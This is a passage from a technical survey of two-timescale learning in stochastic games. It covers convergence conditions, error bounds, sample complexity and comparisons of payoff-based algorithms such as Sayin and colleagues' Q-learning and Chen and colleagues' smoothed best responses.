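Now let the state values move. In each state the sum v_1(s) + v_2(s) moves towards the sum of the players' average action values. The bound on W, together with a matching lower bound, limits the absolute value of that target to κΔ + κτ log(n_1 n_2), plus a vanishing error. The immediate rewards cancel, so Δ is at most γ times the largest mismatch between the players' values in any state. If κγ < 1, the mismatch therefore shrinks until it is at most

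κτξ/(1 − κγ),

where τ is the final temperature and ξ is the largest value of log(n_1 n_2) over all states. This explains why κ must lie between 1 and 1/γ. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe the same two requirements in the proof for fictitious play: the lower limit makes the Lyapunov function valid, and the upper one makes the game in each state approach a zero-sum game.

In a nearly zero-sum matrix game, a player's average action value is close to the amount it can guarantee. The slow update is therefore Shapley's calculation, carried out in small steps and with an error:

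v_i(s) ← v_i(s) + λ_c [val Q_i(s) + error − v_i(s)].

The long-run error is at most ξτ(2 + κ − κγ)/(1 − κγ). When the values are a distance d from equilibrium, they move towards points whose distance from equilibrium is at most γd plus this error. In the limit, the values are therefore within the error divided by 1 − γ of equilibrium.

### Uneven visits

The proof treats the values of all other states as fixed while one state's action values converge. Each state's step sizes depend on its own visit count, so the condition λ_c/μ_c → 0 compares the fast and slow step sizes only at equal counts.

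A schedule can satisfy that condition and still fail when visits are uneven. For counts c from n! to (n+1)! − 1, let μ_c = 1/n! and λ_c = 1/(n · n!). Both sequences meet the Robbins-Monro conditions, and their ratio is 1/n. Suppose one state is visited twice as often as another. While the more frequent state's count rises from (n+1)! to 2(n+1)!, its fast steps add up to one unit of time. Meanwhile, the other state's count is still below (n+1)!, so it still uses the larger slow step 1/(n · n!), and its slow steps add up to (n+1)/(2n), which is more than half a unit. This happens for every n, so the other state's value never becomes nearly constant on the fast timescale.

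*Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games* rules out such schedules by requiring, for every m between 0 and 1,

λ_{⌊mc⌋}/μ_c → 0.

Sayin and colleagues' condition also limits how long the fast and slow steps can take to separate. For any ratio and any m, once c passes a threshold, the slow step can exceed that ratio times μ_c only at counts below mc. The threshold grows at most polynomially as the ratio shrinks. The game may go a long time without visiting a state while other values change, but the probability of such an absence falls exponentially with its length, which outweighs the threshold's polynomial growth. The steps μ_c = c^{−a} and λ_c = c^{−b}, with 1/2 < a < b ≤ 1, satisfy both papers' conditions. With these steps, the value of a rarely visited state is updated in larger slow steps, but these at most make up for its fewer updates.

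The game must also keep returning to every state. If the temperature stays positive, the game only needs some sequence of actions that can lead from any state to any other, because softmax gives every action a positive minimum probability. If the temperature goes to zero, so does that minimum, and every sequence of actions must then have a positive chance of reaching each state within some fixed number of stages. The two-state example meets only the weaker condition, since players who always choose T in A never reach B. A small probability of moving from A to B after every joint action would satisfy the stronger one.

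### How close the values get

With steps as above and a final temperature τ > 0, Sayin and colleagues prove that with probability one

limsup |v_i(s) − v_i*(s)| ≤ τξ g(γ), where g(γ) = (2 + κ − κγ)/((1 − κγ)(1 − γ)),

and v_i* is the equilibrium value. If players also cool slowly enough, and the stronger condition on visits holds, the values converge exactly.

For their weighted average strategies, the most that a player can gain by deviating is at most τξ h(γ) in the limit, with

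h(γ) = [4γ g(γ) + 2(1 + κ)/(1 − κγ)]/(1 − γ).

Under the conditions for exact convergence, this gain goes to zero too.

The simulated game with a fixed final temperature had γ = 0.6, three actions per player and a final temperature of 0.0002. Here ξ = log 9 ≈ 2.2, and with κ near 1, g(γ) is about 15. The values therefore end within about 0.007 of equilibrium. The bound for strategies is looser and grows much faster with γ:

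| γ | Largest possible value when rewards are at most 1 | Bound on the error in values | Bound on the gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.024 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.092 | 3.5 |

A player can also use the algorithm against an opponent who is not learning. If the opponent's strategy converges and always gives every action positive probability, the player's average strategy approaches a best response, up to an error proportional to the final temperature. The proof treats the opponent as part of the environment, leaving a one-player game.

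### What the simulations test

Sayin and colleagues ran the five-state game 20 times with fast steps c^{−0.9} and slow steps 1/c. As the estimated values approached the equilibrium values, the variation between runs shrank. The separate runs with cooling, described earlier, gave similar results.

These runs provide good evidence that the values converge, but they hardly test the bound of 0.007. The temperature on the c-th visit to a state was about 45,000/c + 0.0002, which is still 0.045 after a million visits and falls to twice its limit of 0.0002 only after about 225 million. The rewards were also very uneven, growing with the state number s in proportion to exp(s²). Rewards in state 5 were roughly 8,000 times as large as in state 4, so the matrix games in the other four states consisted almost entirely of future value.

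A larger test used 20 states, ten actions per player and γ = 0.5, again once with a positive final temperature and once with cooling to zero. The values converged in both versions. However, the first version would stop cooling only at a temperature of 0.02, which the schedule takes about 10^363 visits to a state to reach, so both versions used the same temperatures throughout and differed only in their transition probabilities.

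### Fictitious play with slow Q-values

If players can see each other's actions, they can form beliefs about the opponent's strategy in each state. In *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games*, Muhammed Sayin, Francesca Parise and Asuman Ozdaglar combine these beliefs with a table of payoffs Q_i(s, a) for joint actions. Players choose exact best responses to their beliefs. They update the beliefs quickly and the table slowly.

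In a Markov game, the beliefs update faster than the table entries. This reverses the order in two-timescale fictitious play for a repeated game, where each entry estimates a fixed number. A Markov game's entries include future values, which depend on the strategies, so updating them quickly would keep changing the game that the beliefs are about.

When players know the rewards and transition probabilities, they can update every entry for the current state without noise. The beliefs then converge with probability one to an equilibrium if the game visits every state infinitely often, the step sizes shrink but have infinite sums, and λ_c/μ_c → 0. If the game is only nearly zero-sum, with the players' rewards summing to at most d in absolute value, their Q-values end within d(1 + γ)/(γ(1 − γ)²) of the values that each can guarantee, which is about 17d at γ = 0.6.

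Players who do not know the game update only the entry for the joint action they have just played, and explore with probability ε. Joint actions occur less often than states, which is why this version needs the stronger condition on uneven visits. The limit is now only near equilibrium. With D the sum of the players' largest absolute rewards divided by 1 − γ, the possible gain from deviating is at most

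2εD(1 + γ)²/(γ(1 − γ)³).

The test game had three states, four actions per player, γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02. The estimated values converged to the equilibrium values, but more slowly and with more noise when the players did not know the game. At these settings, the theorem bounds a player's gain from changing strategy at about 200R, where R is the largest reward, but no player could gain more than 10R anyway. The theorem therefore does not show how close these strategies are to equilibrium. A useful bound would require ε to be thousands of times smaller.

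### A slow variable that defines the strategy

A table with an entry for every state is impractical when there are many states. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, replace the table with a formula that has fewer parameters. In the linear case they analyse, player i describes each state-action pair by a list of features φ(s, a) and estimates its value as φ(s, a) · w.

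Each player keeps two sets of parameters, w and θ. The fast set w estimates payoffs from observed rewards, and the slow set follows it:

θ ← θ + λ(w − θ).

The player's strategy is the softmax response to the values φ(s, a) · θ, so the slow variable θ again defines the strategy. The long-run values stay fixed during a block of K plays, and all players update them together at the end of each block. If λ were 1, θ would copy w, and the method would essentially reduce to the deep Q-network, a standard single-agent algorithm that also keeps a frozen copy of its parameters to estimate future value.

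Moving θ part of the way towards w does not move the strategy in a straight line, because softmax is nonlinear. Chen and colleagues therefore follow the action values that θ implies. In one state, write x_i for player i's values, X_i for its payoff matrix, and σ for the softmax function. With accurate fast estimates, the slow equation is

x_i' = X_i σ(x_{-i}) − x_i.

This is the same equation as for individual Q-learning. When X_i is invertible, the change of variable z_{-i} = X_i^{−1} x_i turns it into the smoothed best-response dynamics, which have the regularised Nash gap as a Lyapunov function. But z_{-i} need not be a probability distribution. In the running example, player 1's values (1, 0) give z_2 = (1, 1), so no strategy of player 2 could produce those values.

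Chen and colleagues extend the Nash gap to such points. Their Lyapunov function is the minimum, over strategies, of the regularised gap plus a penalty for the part of the players' values that the strategies do not explain. The inverse matrices cancel in the final formula, so the result also covers payoff matrices that have no inverse. Sayin and colleagues handle the same problem by comparing the action values with one particular strategy, the opponent's average.

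The resulting theorem bounds the expected Nash gap of the players' current strategies, whereas Sayin and colleagues' theorem covers only averages. Its assumptions are demanding:

- The features must be able to represent exactly every payoff estimate that the algorithm might need to learn.
- Every strategy that softmax can produce must keep exploring enough to identify all the parameters, with a common positive lower bound.
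- The fast parameters must stay within a ball whose required size depends on the unknown game.

The exploration assumption fails as stated even for an ordinary table of action values, because large enough parameters make some actions arbitrarily rare. Limiting the size of the parameters restores a positive lower bound on the action probabilities, but this bound falls exponentially as the temperature goes to zero.

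### Team games

If all players receive the same reward, Shapley's argument no longer works, because different equilibria can have different values and the update need not be a contraction. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) gives one payoff-based algorithm for both these team games and two-player zero-sum games. The algorithm updates action values fastest, dividing each step by the action's probability. It moves strategies more slowly, towards the best action with some exploration ε mixed in, and updates state values slowest.

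The proof for team games uses near-monotonicity instead of contraction. When each player moves towards a better response, the common payoff tends to rise. Noise, simultaneous moves and differences between the players' estimates can lower it temporarily, but Donmez and colleagues show that the total size of any later fall tends to zero. Since the payoff estimates are also bounded, they must converge. Donmez and colleagues write out this proof for two players and state that it extends to more. For zero-sum games, they give only the main steps and rely on earlier proofs.

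In both classes, with probability one the gain from deviating from the current strategies is in the limit at most

2εR/(1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest expected reward in absolute value. With γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02, this bound equals R, about 200 times smaller than the bound for fictitious play. The improvement comes from building exploration into the game itself, as in the earlier bound for δ-greedy play, but here into the transitions as well as the rewards.

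The conditions are stricter than for decentralized Q-learning. Every joint action must have a positive probability of leading from any state to any other in a single stage, and Donmez and colleagues leave weaker conditions for team games to future work. If the action-value steps are k^{−a}, the strategy steps k^{−b} and the state-value steps 1/k, the team result also requires b ≥ 3a/2 and a + b > 3/2. Together, these two inequalities require b > 0.9. After a million plays, the state-value steps are therefore more than a quarter as large as the strategy steps, so the state values do not yet change much more slowly than the strategies.

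### Potential, polymatrix and general-sum games

Adding the true future values to the rewards preserves the structure of zero-sum and team games, but not that of most other classes. Each matrix game stays zero-sum when the players' values sum to zero, and stays a team game when the players have common values.

A Markov game can have an unstable equilibrium even if the immediate rewards in every state form a potential game. Suppose state A gives no immediate rewards and each of its nine joint actions leads to a different state. In each of those states, the players have only one action, receive the corresponding payoffs from Shapley's variant of rock-paper-scissors, and then return to A. The immediate rewards in every state trivially form a potential game. But once the players have learned the values, the matrix game in A is Shapley's game multiplied by γ, plus constants. With softmax, its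 equilibrium is unstable whenever τ is below γ/6.

Convergence results therefore require the structure to hold for long-run payoffs. Donmez and colleagues list several proofs that independent policy gradient methods, in which players follow the slope of their own long-run payoff, converge in Markov potential games. Their own theorem covers only common rewards. The earlier work on networked separable interactions restricts the transitions in polymatrix games so that payoffs remain sums of pairwise terms after players add future values.

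In general-sum Markov games, smoothed best responses can cycle even when there is only one state, since every repeated game is a one-state Markov game. Recent work therefore often aims for something other than a Nash equilibrium. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) uses slowly changing weighted averages for the state values. Its target is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint play, possibly with correlated actions, from which no player would gain by committing in advance to a different strategy.

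*Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) instead changes the players' preferences, making them risk-averse and smoothing their responses. Under its assumptions, the resulting equilibrium is unique and the value update is a contraction. The update needs only one step size because it solves each state's matrix game directly, whereas a payoff-based player would have to learn the solution.

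Two-speed analysis can describe learning in general-sum games even when it cannot guarantee an equilibrium. Kerzreho (2025), in *Homogenization of Multi-agent Learning Dynamics in Finite-state Markov Games*, treats the game's state as the fast variable and all the learners' parameters as slow. If the state process keeps mixing and the updates are continuous, the parameters follow a differential equation that averages over the states, though its solutions may cycle.

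*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) separates the two timescales by dividing play into epochs. Players keep their beliefs about each other fixed during an epoch while their values and strategies approach a smoothed best response to those beliefs. They revise the beliefs between epochs. The paper studies which outcomes are stochastically stable, meaning they keep a positive share of long-run play as random disturbances become rare.

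## How fast the learning converges

A convergence rate describes how the error shrinks with the number of plays, and sample complexity is the number of plays needed to bring the error below a target ε. For example, if the error after k plays is on the order of k^(−1/4), reaching ε takes on the order of ε^(−4) plays. Most theorems on general recursions bound the squared error, for which the benchmark is 1/k, the rate for an average of k independent rewards.

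### Linear recursions

Konda and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Convergence Rate of Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, found the limiting distribution of the error when both drifts are linear:

x_{k+1} = x_k + λ_k (b_1 − A_11 x_k − A_12 y_k + u_k),

y_{k+1} = y_k + μ_k (b_2 − A_21 x_k − A_22 y_k + w_k).

The noise is independent from one play to the next, with mean zero and a fixed covariance. The fast equation and the reduced equation must both be stable, and λ_k/μ_k must tend to zero. If λ_k = λ_0/k, every eigenvalue of A_11 − A_12 A_22^{−1} A_21 must also have a real part above 1/(2λ_0), so that the effect of the starting point on the reduced equation decays quickly enough.

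Under these conditions, (x_k − x*)/√λ_k approaches a normal distribution whose covariance does not depend on the fast steps. The covariance is the same as if y were the exact solution of its own noisy equation at every play, so that x received the combined noise u_k − A_12 A_22^{−1} w_k. In the earlier linear example showing the need for separation, this noise is u_k − 3w_k. With λ_k = 1/k and independent noise terms of variance 1, the variance of x_k is therefore about 10/k. The tracking error of y has a larger variance, of order μ_k.

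Running the one-speed recursion in this comparison requires knowing the matrices. Two timescales give the slow variable the same accuracy in the limit without that knowledge. The fast steps still affect how long it takes for this limit to apply. Konda and Tsitsiklis note that a large μ_k can make y oscillate, while a large λ_k/μ_k prolongs the initial phase.

Learning in games is nonlinear because softmax is nonlinear and expected rewards multiply the players' probabilities. *Convergence rate and averaging of nonlinear two-time-scale stochastic approximation algorithms* extends the limit theorem to nonlinear drifts and shows that averaging the iterates lets both variables converge at rate 1/√k. *Nonasymptotic CLT and Error Bounds for Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2025) bounds the distance from the normal limit after any finite number of plays, but only for averaged linear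 recursions.

The linear formula is still useful near a Nash distribution. When the payoff-based algorithm plays matching pennies with rewards of 1 and −1, τ = 0.5 and λ_k = 1/k, the strategy step has no noise of its own, but the rewards add noise of variance 4 to the difference between a player's two action values at each play. The probability of heads changes by about half as much as this difference, which reduces the noise variance to 1. Each player's probability of heads has a variance of about 1/k, and the expected regularised Nash gap is about 10/k. Once play is close to the Nash distribution and the action values track the current strategies, reaching a gap of 0.01 should take about 1,000 plays.

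### Nonlinear recursions

For nonlinear drifts, Doan (2020), in *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, proved that the expected squared error falls at least as fast as k^(−2/3). Chandak, Haque and Bambos (2025), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation with Arbitrary Norm Contractions*, extended this rate to noise from a Markov chain and to contractions in any norm. The choice of norm matters in Markov games, where Shapley's update shrinks the largest error over all states but not necessarily the sum of squared errors. Their bound is of order

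μ_k + λ_k²/μ_k²,

which adds the squares of the noise scale and the lag scale discussed earlier. The two terms balance at μ_k = k^(−2/3) and λ_k = 1/k.

The lag term overestimates the lag when the recursion converges, because the lag then shrinks faster than λ_k/μ_k. Doan (2024), in *Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, reached a rate of 1/k by changing the algorithm so that x and y move along running averages of the noisy updates instead of the updates.

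Chandak (2025), in *O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, kept the original algorithm and traced the exponent 2/3 to the way earlier proofs handled noise in the slow variable. Handling this noise better gives a rate of k^(−a) when the step sizes are μ_k = k^(−a) and λ_k = 1/k, where a can be as close to 1 as desired. If both step sizes are of order 1/k, so that their ratio does not tend to zero, the rate is 1/k.

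Vidyasagar proved a similar result for individual runs instead of averages over runs. With λ_k of order 1/k and μ_k shrinking only slightly more slowly, the squared error multiplied by k^η goes to zero with probability one, for every η below 1. Vidyasagar calls this the best bound to date, which overlooks Chandak's result. The theorem also requires the constant in λ_k to be large enough, a condition Vidyasagar does not state. For example, if the reduced equation is x' = −x/10 and λ_k = 1/k, the squared error falls only like k^(−0.2) even without noise. Konda and Tsitsiklis's eigenvalue condition rules out this case.

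The lag term can persist when the step sizes are constant. Lamouri and colleagues bound the squared error by a quantity of order μ + λ²/μ² after the effect of the starting point has died out, and they construct an example in which the λ²/μ² term remains.

### Which of these theorems apply to games

All the nonlinear theorems require the fast equation to pull the estimates towards their rest point at some minimum rate. The payoff-based algorithm meets this condition when rewards are bounded, although the rate for a rare action can be very small.

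The condition on the slow equation is harder to meet. Chandak's theorem and the one by Chandak, Haque and Bambos both require the players' joint smoothed best response to be a contraction. In matching pennies with rewards of 1 and −1, a player's response near the equilibrium changes 1/τ times as much as the opponent's strategy, so these theorems apply only when τ is above 1.

Doan's condition, strong monotonicity, requires the distance between the slow equation's solution and its rest point always to shrink. This holds in matching pennies at τ = 0.5 but not at τ = 0.1. For example, at τ = 0.1, players who choose heads with probabilities 0.54 and 0.38 briefly move further from the equilibrium.

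Vidyasagar's Lyapunov condition suits two-player zero-sum games better, because the regularised Nash gap decreases exponentially in these games at any temperature. In a region where every action's probability is at least some fixed positive minimum, the gap also lies between two constant multiples of the squared distance from the Nash distribution. The strategies never leave such a region, so the proof still applies, and a suitable constant in λ_k gives a convergence rate close to 1/k.

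Singh and colleagues also use a Lyapunov function instead of a contraction for the slow variable. Their theorem allows the noise to come from a Markov chain whose transitions depend on the slow variable, whereas the chain in Chandak, Haque and Bambos's theorem has fixed transition probabilities. This covers the dependence in a repeated game, where the players' slowly changing strategies determine which joint actions occur. Applied to the square root of the regularised gap, the theorem gives the gap a convergence rate arbitrarily close to k^(−2/3), with probability one.

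It does not cover decentralized Q-learning in Markov games, because the strategies in that algorithm depend on the action values, which are updated on the fast timescale. In 2024, Doan described its finite-time convergence rate as completely unknown.

### The payoff-based algorithm at a fixed ratio

The general theorems leave their constants in terms of quantities that depend on the game. Chen and colleagues work out explicit constants for the payoff-based algorithm in two-player zero-sum games. They set λ_k = cμ_k for a fixed ratio c, so the two step sizes shrink together or both stay constant. (In the linear example, c stood for the inverse of this ratio.) Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and m is the larger of the players' numbers of actions. The guaranteed minimum probability of every action is then

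ℓ = 1/((m − 1)e^{2/τ} + 1).

The proof follows two quantities at once, the regularised Nash gap V and the total squared tracking error E of the players' action values. In outline, and in expectation,

V_{k+1} ≤ (1 − 3λ_k/4) V_k + Aλ_k E_k + Bλ_k²,

E_{k+1} ≤ (1 − ℓμ_k) E_k + Cμ_k² + D(λ_k²/(ℓμ_k))(V_k + E_k).

The first inequality comes from the decrease of V under the smoothed best-response dynamics. The term with A accounts for players responding to inaccurate value estimates, and the term with B accounts for their strategies moving in finite steps. In the second inequality, the estimates improve at rate ℓμ_k, reward noise adds Cμ_k², and the last term accounts for the estimates lagging behind the changing strategies.

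Neither inequality is enough alone, because each contains the other quantity. Adding them works if c is small. The harm that value errors do to V, Aλ_k E_k, is then only a fraction of ℓμ_k E_k, the rate at which those errors disappear. Similarly, the lag caused by V is only a fraction of V's own decrease. The sum therefore shrinks at a rate proportional to λ_k, apart from noise. Chen and colleagues require τ ≤ 1 and

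c ≤ min{τℓ³/32, ℓτ³/(128m²)}.

At low temperatures, the first limit is the smaller one. One of its three factors of ℓ comes from slow learning about rare actions. The other two come from the entropy term in V, whose curvature can reach 1/ℓ where an action is rare, so small errors in the response can be more harmful there.

### The bound term by term

With constant steps, Chen and colleagues' theorem bounds the expected regularised gap after K plays by

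(4 + 2τ log m + 2m)(1 − λ/4)^K + 8(τ/ℓ + m²/τ)λ + 64μ/c.

The first term is what remains of the initial error. The second is the error from following a curved path in finite steps. The third comes from noise in the rewards and is usually the largest, because it is divided by the tiny ratio c. To reduce the third term to ε, players need μ proportional to εc, and hence λ proportional to εc². The initial error takes about 1/λ plays to decay, so the total number of plays is of order 1/(εc²), up to a logarithmic factor.

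With steps that shrink like 1/k, the bound shrinks like 1/K. At a fixed temperature, reaching an ε-Nash distribution, meaning one with an expected regularised gap of at most ε, therefore takes on the order of 1/ε plays. The bound also limits the expected squared distance from the Nash distribution, because the gap is at least τ/2 times the squared distance.

The constants in the bound are very large. If λ_k = β/(k + h), with β just above the required minimum of 4, the bound is about 5,600/(c²K) for large K. With two actions per player, it reaches a target of 0.1 after about 2 × 10^13 plays at τ = 1 and 7 × 10^18 at τ = 0.5. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies at τ = 0.5, the linear calculation gave a gap of about 10/k, which falls to 0.1 after 100 plays. That calculation leaves out the time needed to get near the equilibrium, but that time is unlikely to explain a difference of a factor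 of more than 10^16. The theorem covers every zero-sum game of this size, and its proof allows for an action staying at its minimum probability throughout.

### Is one timescale enough?

Chen and colleagues call their algorithm single-timescale, which is correct in the usual technical sense because the ratio of the step sizes does not tend to zero. But at the ratios their theorem permits, the strategies still change far more slowly than the values. For comparison, the last column below shows which ratios keep the equilibrium of matching pennies stable when the dynamics of values and strategies are linearised together.

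| τ | Minimum probability ℓ, two actions | Largest ratio c the theorem permits | Ratios that keep matching pennies stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 5 × 10^(−5) | any |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 9 × 10^(−8) | any below 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10^(−9) | 3 × 10^(−29) | any below 0.005 |

At τ = 0.5, the permitted step sizes are further apart than those of an ordinary two-timescale schedule. With μ_k = k^(−2/3) and λ_k = 1/k, the ratio λ_k/μ_k takes about 10^21 plays to fall to 9 × 10^(−8). The theorem therefore requires an extreme separation from the first play instead of one that develops gradually.

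The last column gives better support for using one timescale. In matching pennies, the ratio only has to fall to about τ²/2 at low temperatures, whereas the theorem's limit falls exponentially in 1/τ. But this is a local calculation for a game in which both actions have probability 1/2 at equilibrium. An equilibrium with rare actions would need more separation between the timescales, because the values of rare actions adjust more slowly.

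Chen and colleagues' limit on c for repeated games depends only on the temperature, the range of rewards and the larger of the two players' action counts. Unlike the threshold for a general recursion, it does not depend on unknown payoffs. A player who knows nothing about the opponent would still have to guess how many actions the opponent has. The theorem shows that convergence does not require a vanishing ratio, but it does not provide a practical ratio.

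### From a Nash distribution to a Nash equilibrium

The smoothing bias can be as large as 2τ log m, so players who want an ordinary Nash gap of at most ε must lower τ in proportion to ε, which makes ℓ exponentially small. With two actions and ε = 0.1, Chen and colleagues' bound on the number of plays for the softmax algorithm exceeds 10^170.

The 2023 conference version, *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, gave complexities of order 1/ε for repeated games and 1/ε² for Markov games "up to a smoothing bias". That qualification concealed the exponential cost of removing the bias. The revised paper identifies too little exploration as the cause. Its remedy is the mixture of softmax and uniform responses described earlier, with weight τ on the uniform part. With constant steps and c no more than half the new minimum probability, the expected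 Nash gap is at most

20√m K(1 − λ)^K + 2mμ/τ + 32m^{3/2}√μ/τ^{3/2} + 40m³c/τ² + 18mτ.

The exponent in the final complexity follows from these terms:

- The bias 18mτ requires τ to be of order ε.
- The lag term, 40m³c/τ², requires c to be of order ε³.
- The noise term containing √μ requires μ to be of order ε⁵.
- The strategy step λ = cμ is therefore of order ε⁸, and players need about 1/λ plays, or ε^(−8) apart from logarithms.

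Halving the target thus multiplies the bound by 256. The constants are again large. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 10^27 plays, even when the error is divided among the terms in the best way. That is far below 10^170, but it is not an estimate of how long learning takes in a typical game.

### Markov games

For two-player zero-sum Markov games, Chen and colleagues run the same algorithm in each state while holding the state values fixed for K plays. Each player then replaces its value of each state with its current average action value there, and the process repeats T times. The players update without communicating, but they must agree on K beforehand.

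The two quantities V and E now refer to the matrix games inside the states, and the proof adds two more. Let S be the largest absolute sum of the two players' values in any state, which measures how far the matrix games are from zero-sum. Let W be the sum of the two players' largest errors in state values. From one block to the next,

S_{t+1} ≤ γS_t + 2√E,

W_{t+1} ≤ γW_t + 4S_t + 4V + 2√E + 6τ log m,

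with V and E taken at the end of the block. The factor γ comes from discounting future values. Sayin and colleagues handled the same mismatch between the players' values with a Lyapunov function that proved convergence but gave no rate. Tracking S explicitly supplies one.

With softmax alone, the error from learning within the blocks falls as K^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, but the smoothing bias remains and the constants are again exponential in 1/τ. With added exploration, the total complexity is again about ε^(−8). The analysis makes the strong assumption that, under every pair of deterministic stationary strategies, the game can get from any state to any other and does not cycle through the states with a fixed period. The earlier two-state example violates this assumption.

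The order ε^(−8) also leaves out a steep dependence on the discount factor γ. With τ, c and μ chosen as before, the block length is proportional to (1 − γ)^(−27), so raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 at the same ε multiplies the bound by about 10^19.

### Faster methods that see the same rewards

Other payoff-based methods have better proven rates. Most use mirror descent, in which a player shifts its strategy towards actions with higher estimated payoffs while a penalty keeps the new strategy close to the previous one. According to Chen and colleagues, work on these methods has reduced the complexity in repeated zero-sum games from ε^(−8) to ε^(−5) and then ε^(−4), again for the players' current strategies.

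Averages of past strategies are easier to bring close to equilibrium than current strategies. Standard methods already bring the averages within order T^(−1/2) of equilibrium after T plays, even when players see only their own rewards. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) therefore has players use their running averages as their current strategies. However, the underlying learning rule requires information about how well each action would do against the opponent's latest unaveraged strategy.

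If a player could see the payoff of every action, it could recover the payoffs against the opponent's t-th strategy by subtraction. Let θ_t be the payoffs against the average of the opponent's first t strategies. The payoffs against the t-th strategy alone are tθ_t − (t − 1)θ_{t−1}. A player who sees only its own reward has to estimate θ_t first, and multiplying by t magnifies the estimation errors. The players must therefore hold each average for longer and longer phases to collect enough rewards, so the method converges at a rate of only T^(−1/5).

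*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea, but phase t lasts about t³ plays. After t phases the players have made about t⁴/4 plays and are within order 1/t of equilibrium, which gives the T^(−1/4) rate. The result holds with high probability and covers convex sets of actions as well as mixed strategies.

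But their players receive better information than in ordinary payoff-based learning. Each player chooses a mixed strategy and observes its exact expected payoff against the opponent's mixed strategy, not the reward from one random pair of actions. To test an alternative strategy, a player moves a fraction t^(−2) of the way towards it and divides the change in payoff by the same fraction. With ordinary random rewards, this division would multiply the noise by t². Maiti and colleagues say that the two settings are not directly comparable.

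There is also a limit to how fast players can converge when they learn only from their own rewards. *The Harder Path* (2026) explains that the best earlier lower bound on the gap was of order T^(−1/2), from the problem of a single player choosing among actions with unknown rewards. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) cites a stronger result, that players who neither coordinate nor communicate cannot in general do better than T^(−1/4). Maiti and colleagues quote the bound as T^(−1/3), which would leave some room to improve on T^(−1/4). The log-barrier method uses a smoothing term that heavily penalises small probabilities, and is designed to reach T^(−1/4) without the players coordinating or fixing the number of plays in advance.

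For repeated games, the ε^(−8) bound of Chen and colleagues can be compared directly with the mirror-descent results, because both count the plays needed under the same feedback for the current strategies to reach a given Nash gap. Chen and colleagues argue against a direct comparison because the algorithms differ, which is too cautious in this setting. Mirror descent has the better guarantees on this measure. Some of its bounds are also stronger because they hold with high probability at every stage, whereas Chen and colleagues bound an expectation and tune the steps to one target. The ε^(−8) result is still useful as the best bound reported for smoothed best responses, an older and simpler way of learning.

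### What seeing the opponent's actions buys

In *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, Zhang (2026) studies a player who sees the opponent's action as well as its own noisy reward. The opponent can follow any strategy and may know the payoff matrix. Zhang measures Nash regret, which over T rounds is T times the value of the game minus the player's expected total reward. For any fixed game, Zhang's algorithm keeps Nash regret below a constant times log² T. If the player cannot see the opponent's actions, no algorithm can keep regret below order √T in all games, even when each player has only two actions.

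Besides seeing the actions, a player needs a suitable rule for learning from them. A player who estimates the payoff table and plays its equilibrium makes errors of order 1/√k, and can lose about that much per play to an opponent who exploits them, or about √T in total. Zhang's player adjusts its strategy after every observed action. If the opponent keeps favouring the actions that exploit an estimation error, the adjustments turn that imbalance into extra reward, which offsets the earlier losses.

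The table leaves out logarithms and constants that depend on the game.

| Result | What a player sees | What becomes smaller than ε | Plays needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, softmax at fixed τ | Own reward | Expected regularised gap of current strategies | ε^(−1) |
| Chen and colleagues, with exploration | Own reward | Expected Nash gap of current strategies | ε^(−8) |
| *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* | Own reward | Nash gap of current strategies | ε^(−5) |
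| Maiti and colleagues | Expected payoff of the mixed strategies | Nash gap of current strategies, with high probability | ε^(−4) |
| Zhang | Own reward and opponent's action | Average shortfall from the value of the game | ε^(−1) |

Low Nash regret does not require equilibrium play, so Zhang's result does not mean that seeing actions reduces the time to equilibrium from ε^(−4) to ε^(−1). In the running example, suppose player 2 plays H with probability 2/5 and player 1 always plays H. Player 1 earns the value of the game, 0.2 per play on average, so its Nash regret is zero. But the players are not at equilibrium, because player 2 could earn 1.2 more per play on average by always playing T.

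## Uses with continuous actions, large populations and unknown parameters

So far, the fast and slow variables have been finite lists of numbers. The same method extends to players who choose from a continuous range of actions and to populations too large to track each player individually. In some of these uses, the strategies are the fast variable because the quantity that players or a manager must learn is fixed or changes slowly.

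| Use | Fast variable | Slow variable | Source of noise | Numerical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous actions | Estimated reward as a function of the action | Strategy, a probability measure | Players' random actions | None |
| Unknown payoff parameter | Strategies | Shared belief about the parameter | Random payoffs | Examples solved by hand |
| Mean-field game | Action values | Population distribution | Random actions and transitions | Small example |
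| Mean-field control | Population distributions | Action values | Random actions and transitions | Small example |
| Steering an unknown game | Players' actions | Prices | Noisy payoff slopes | Simulations |

### A continuum of actions

Prices and transmission powers can take any value in a range, so a player can't keep a separate estimate for each action. Perkins, Mertikopoulos and Leslie, in *Mixed-strategy learning with continuous action sets*, extend the algorithm of Leslie and Collins to actions in an interval. Each player has a function Q_i that gives an estimated reward for every action, and a strategy π_i that is a probability measure on the interval. At every play, each player does the following:

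1. It draws an action from π_i.
2. It moves the whole function towards the rewards that its actions would have earned against the others' actual choices:
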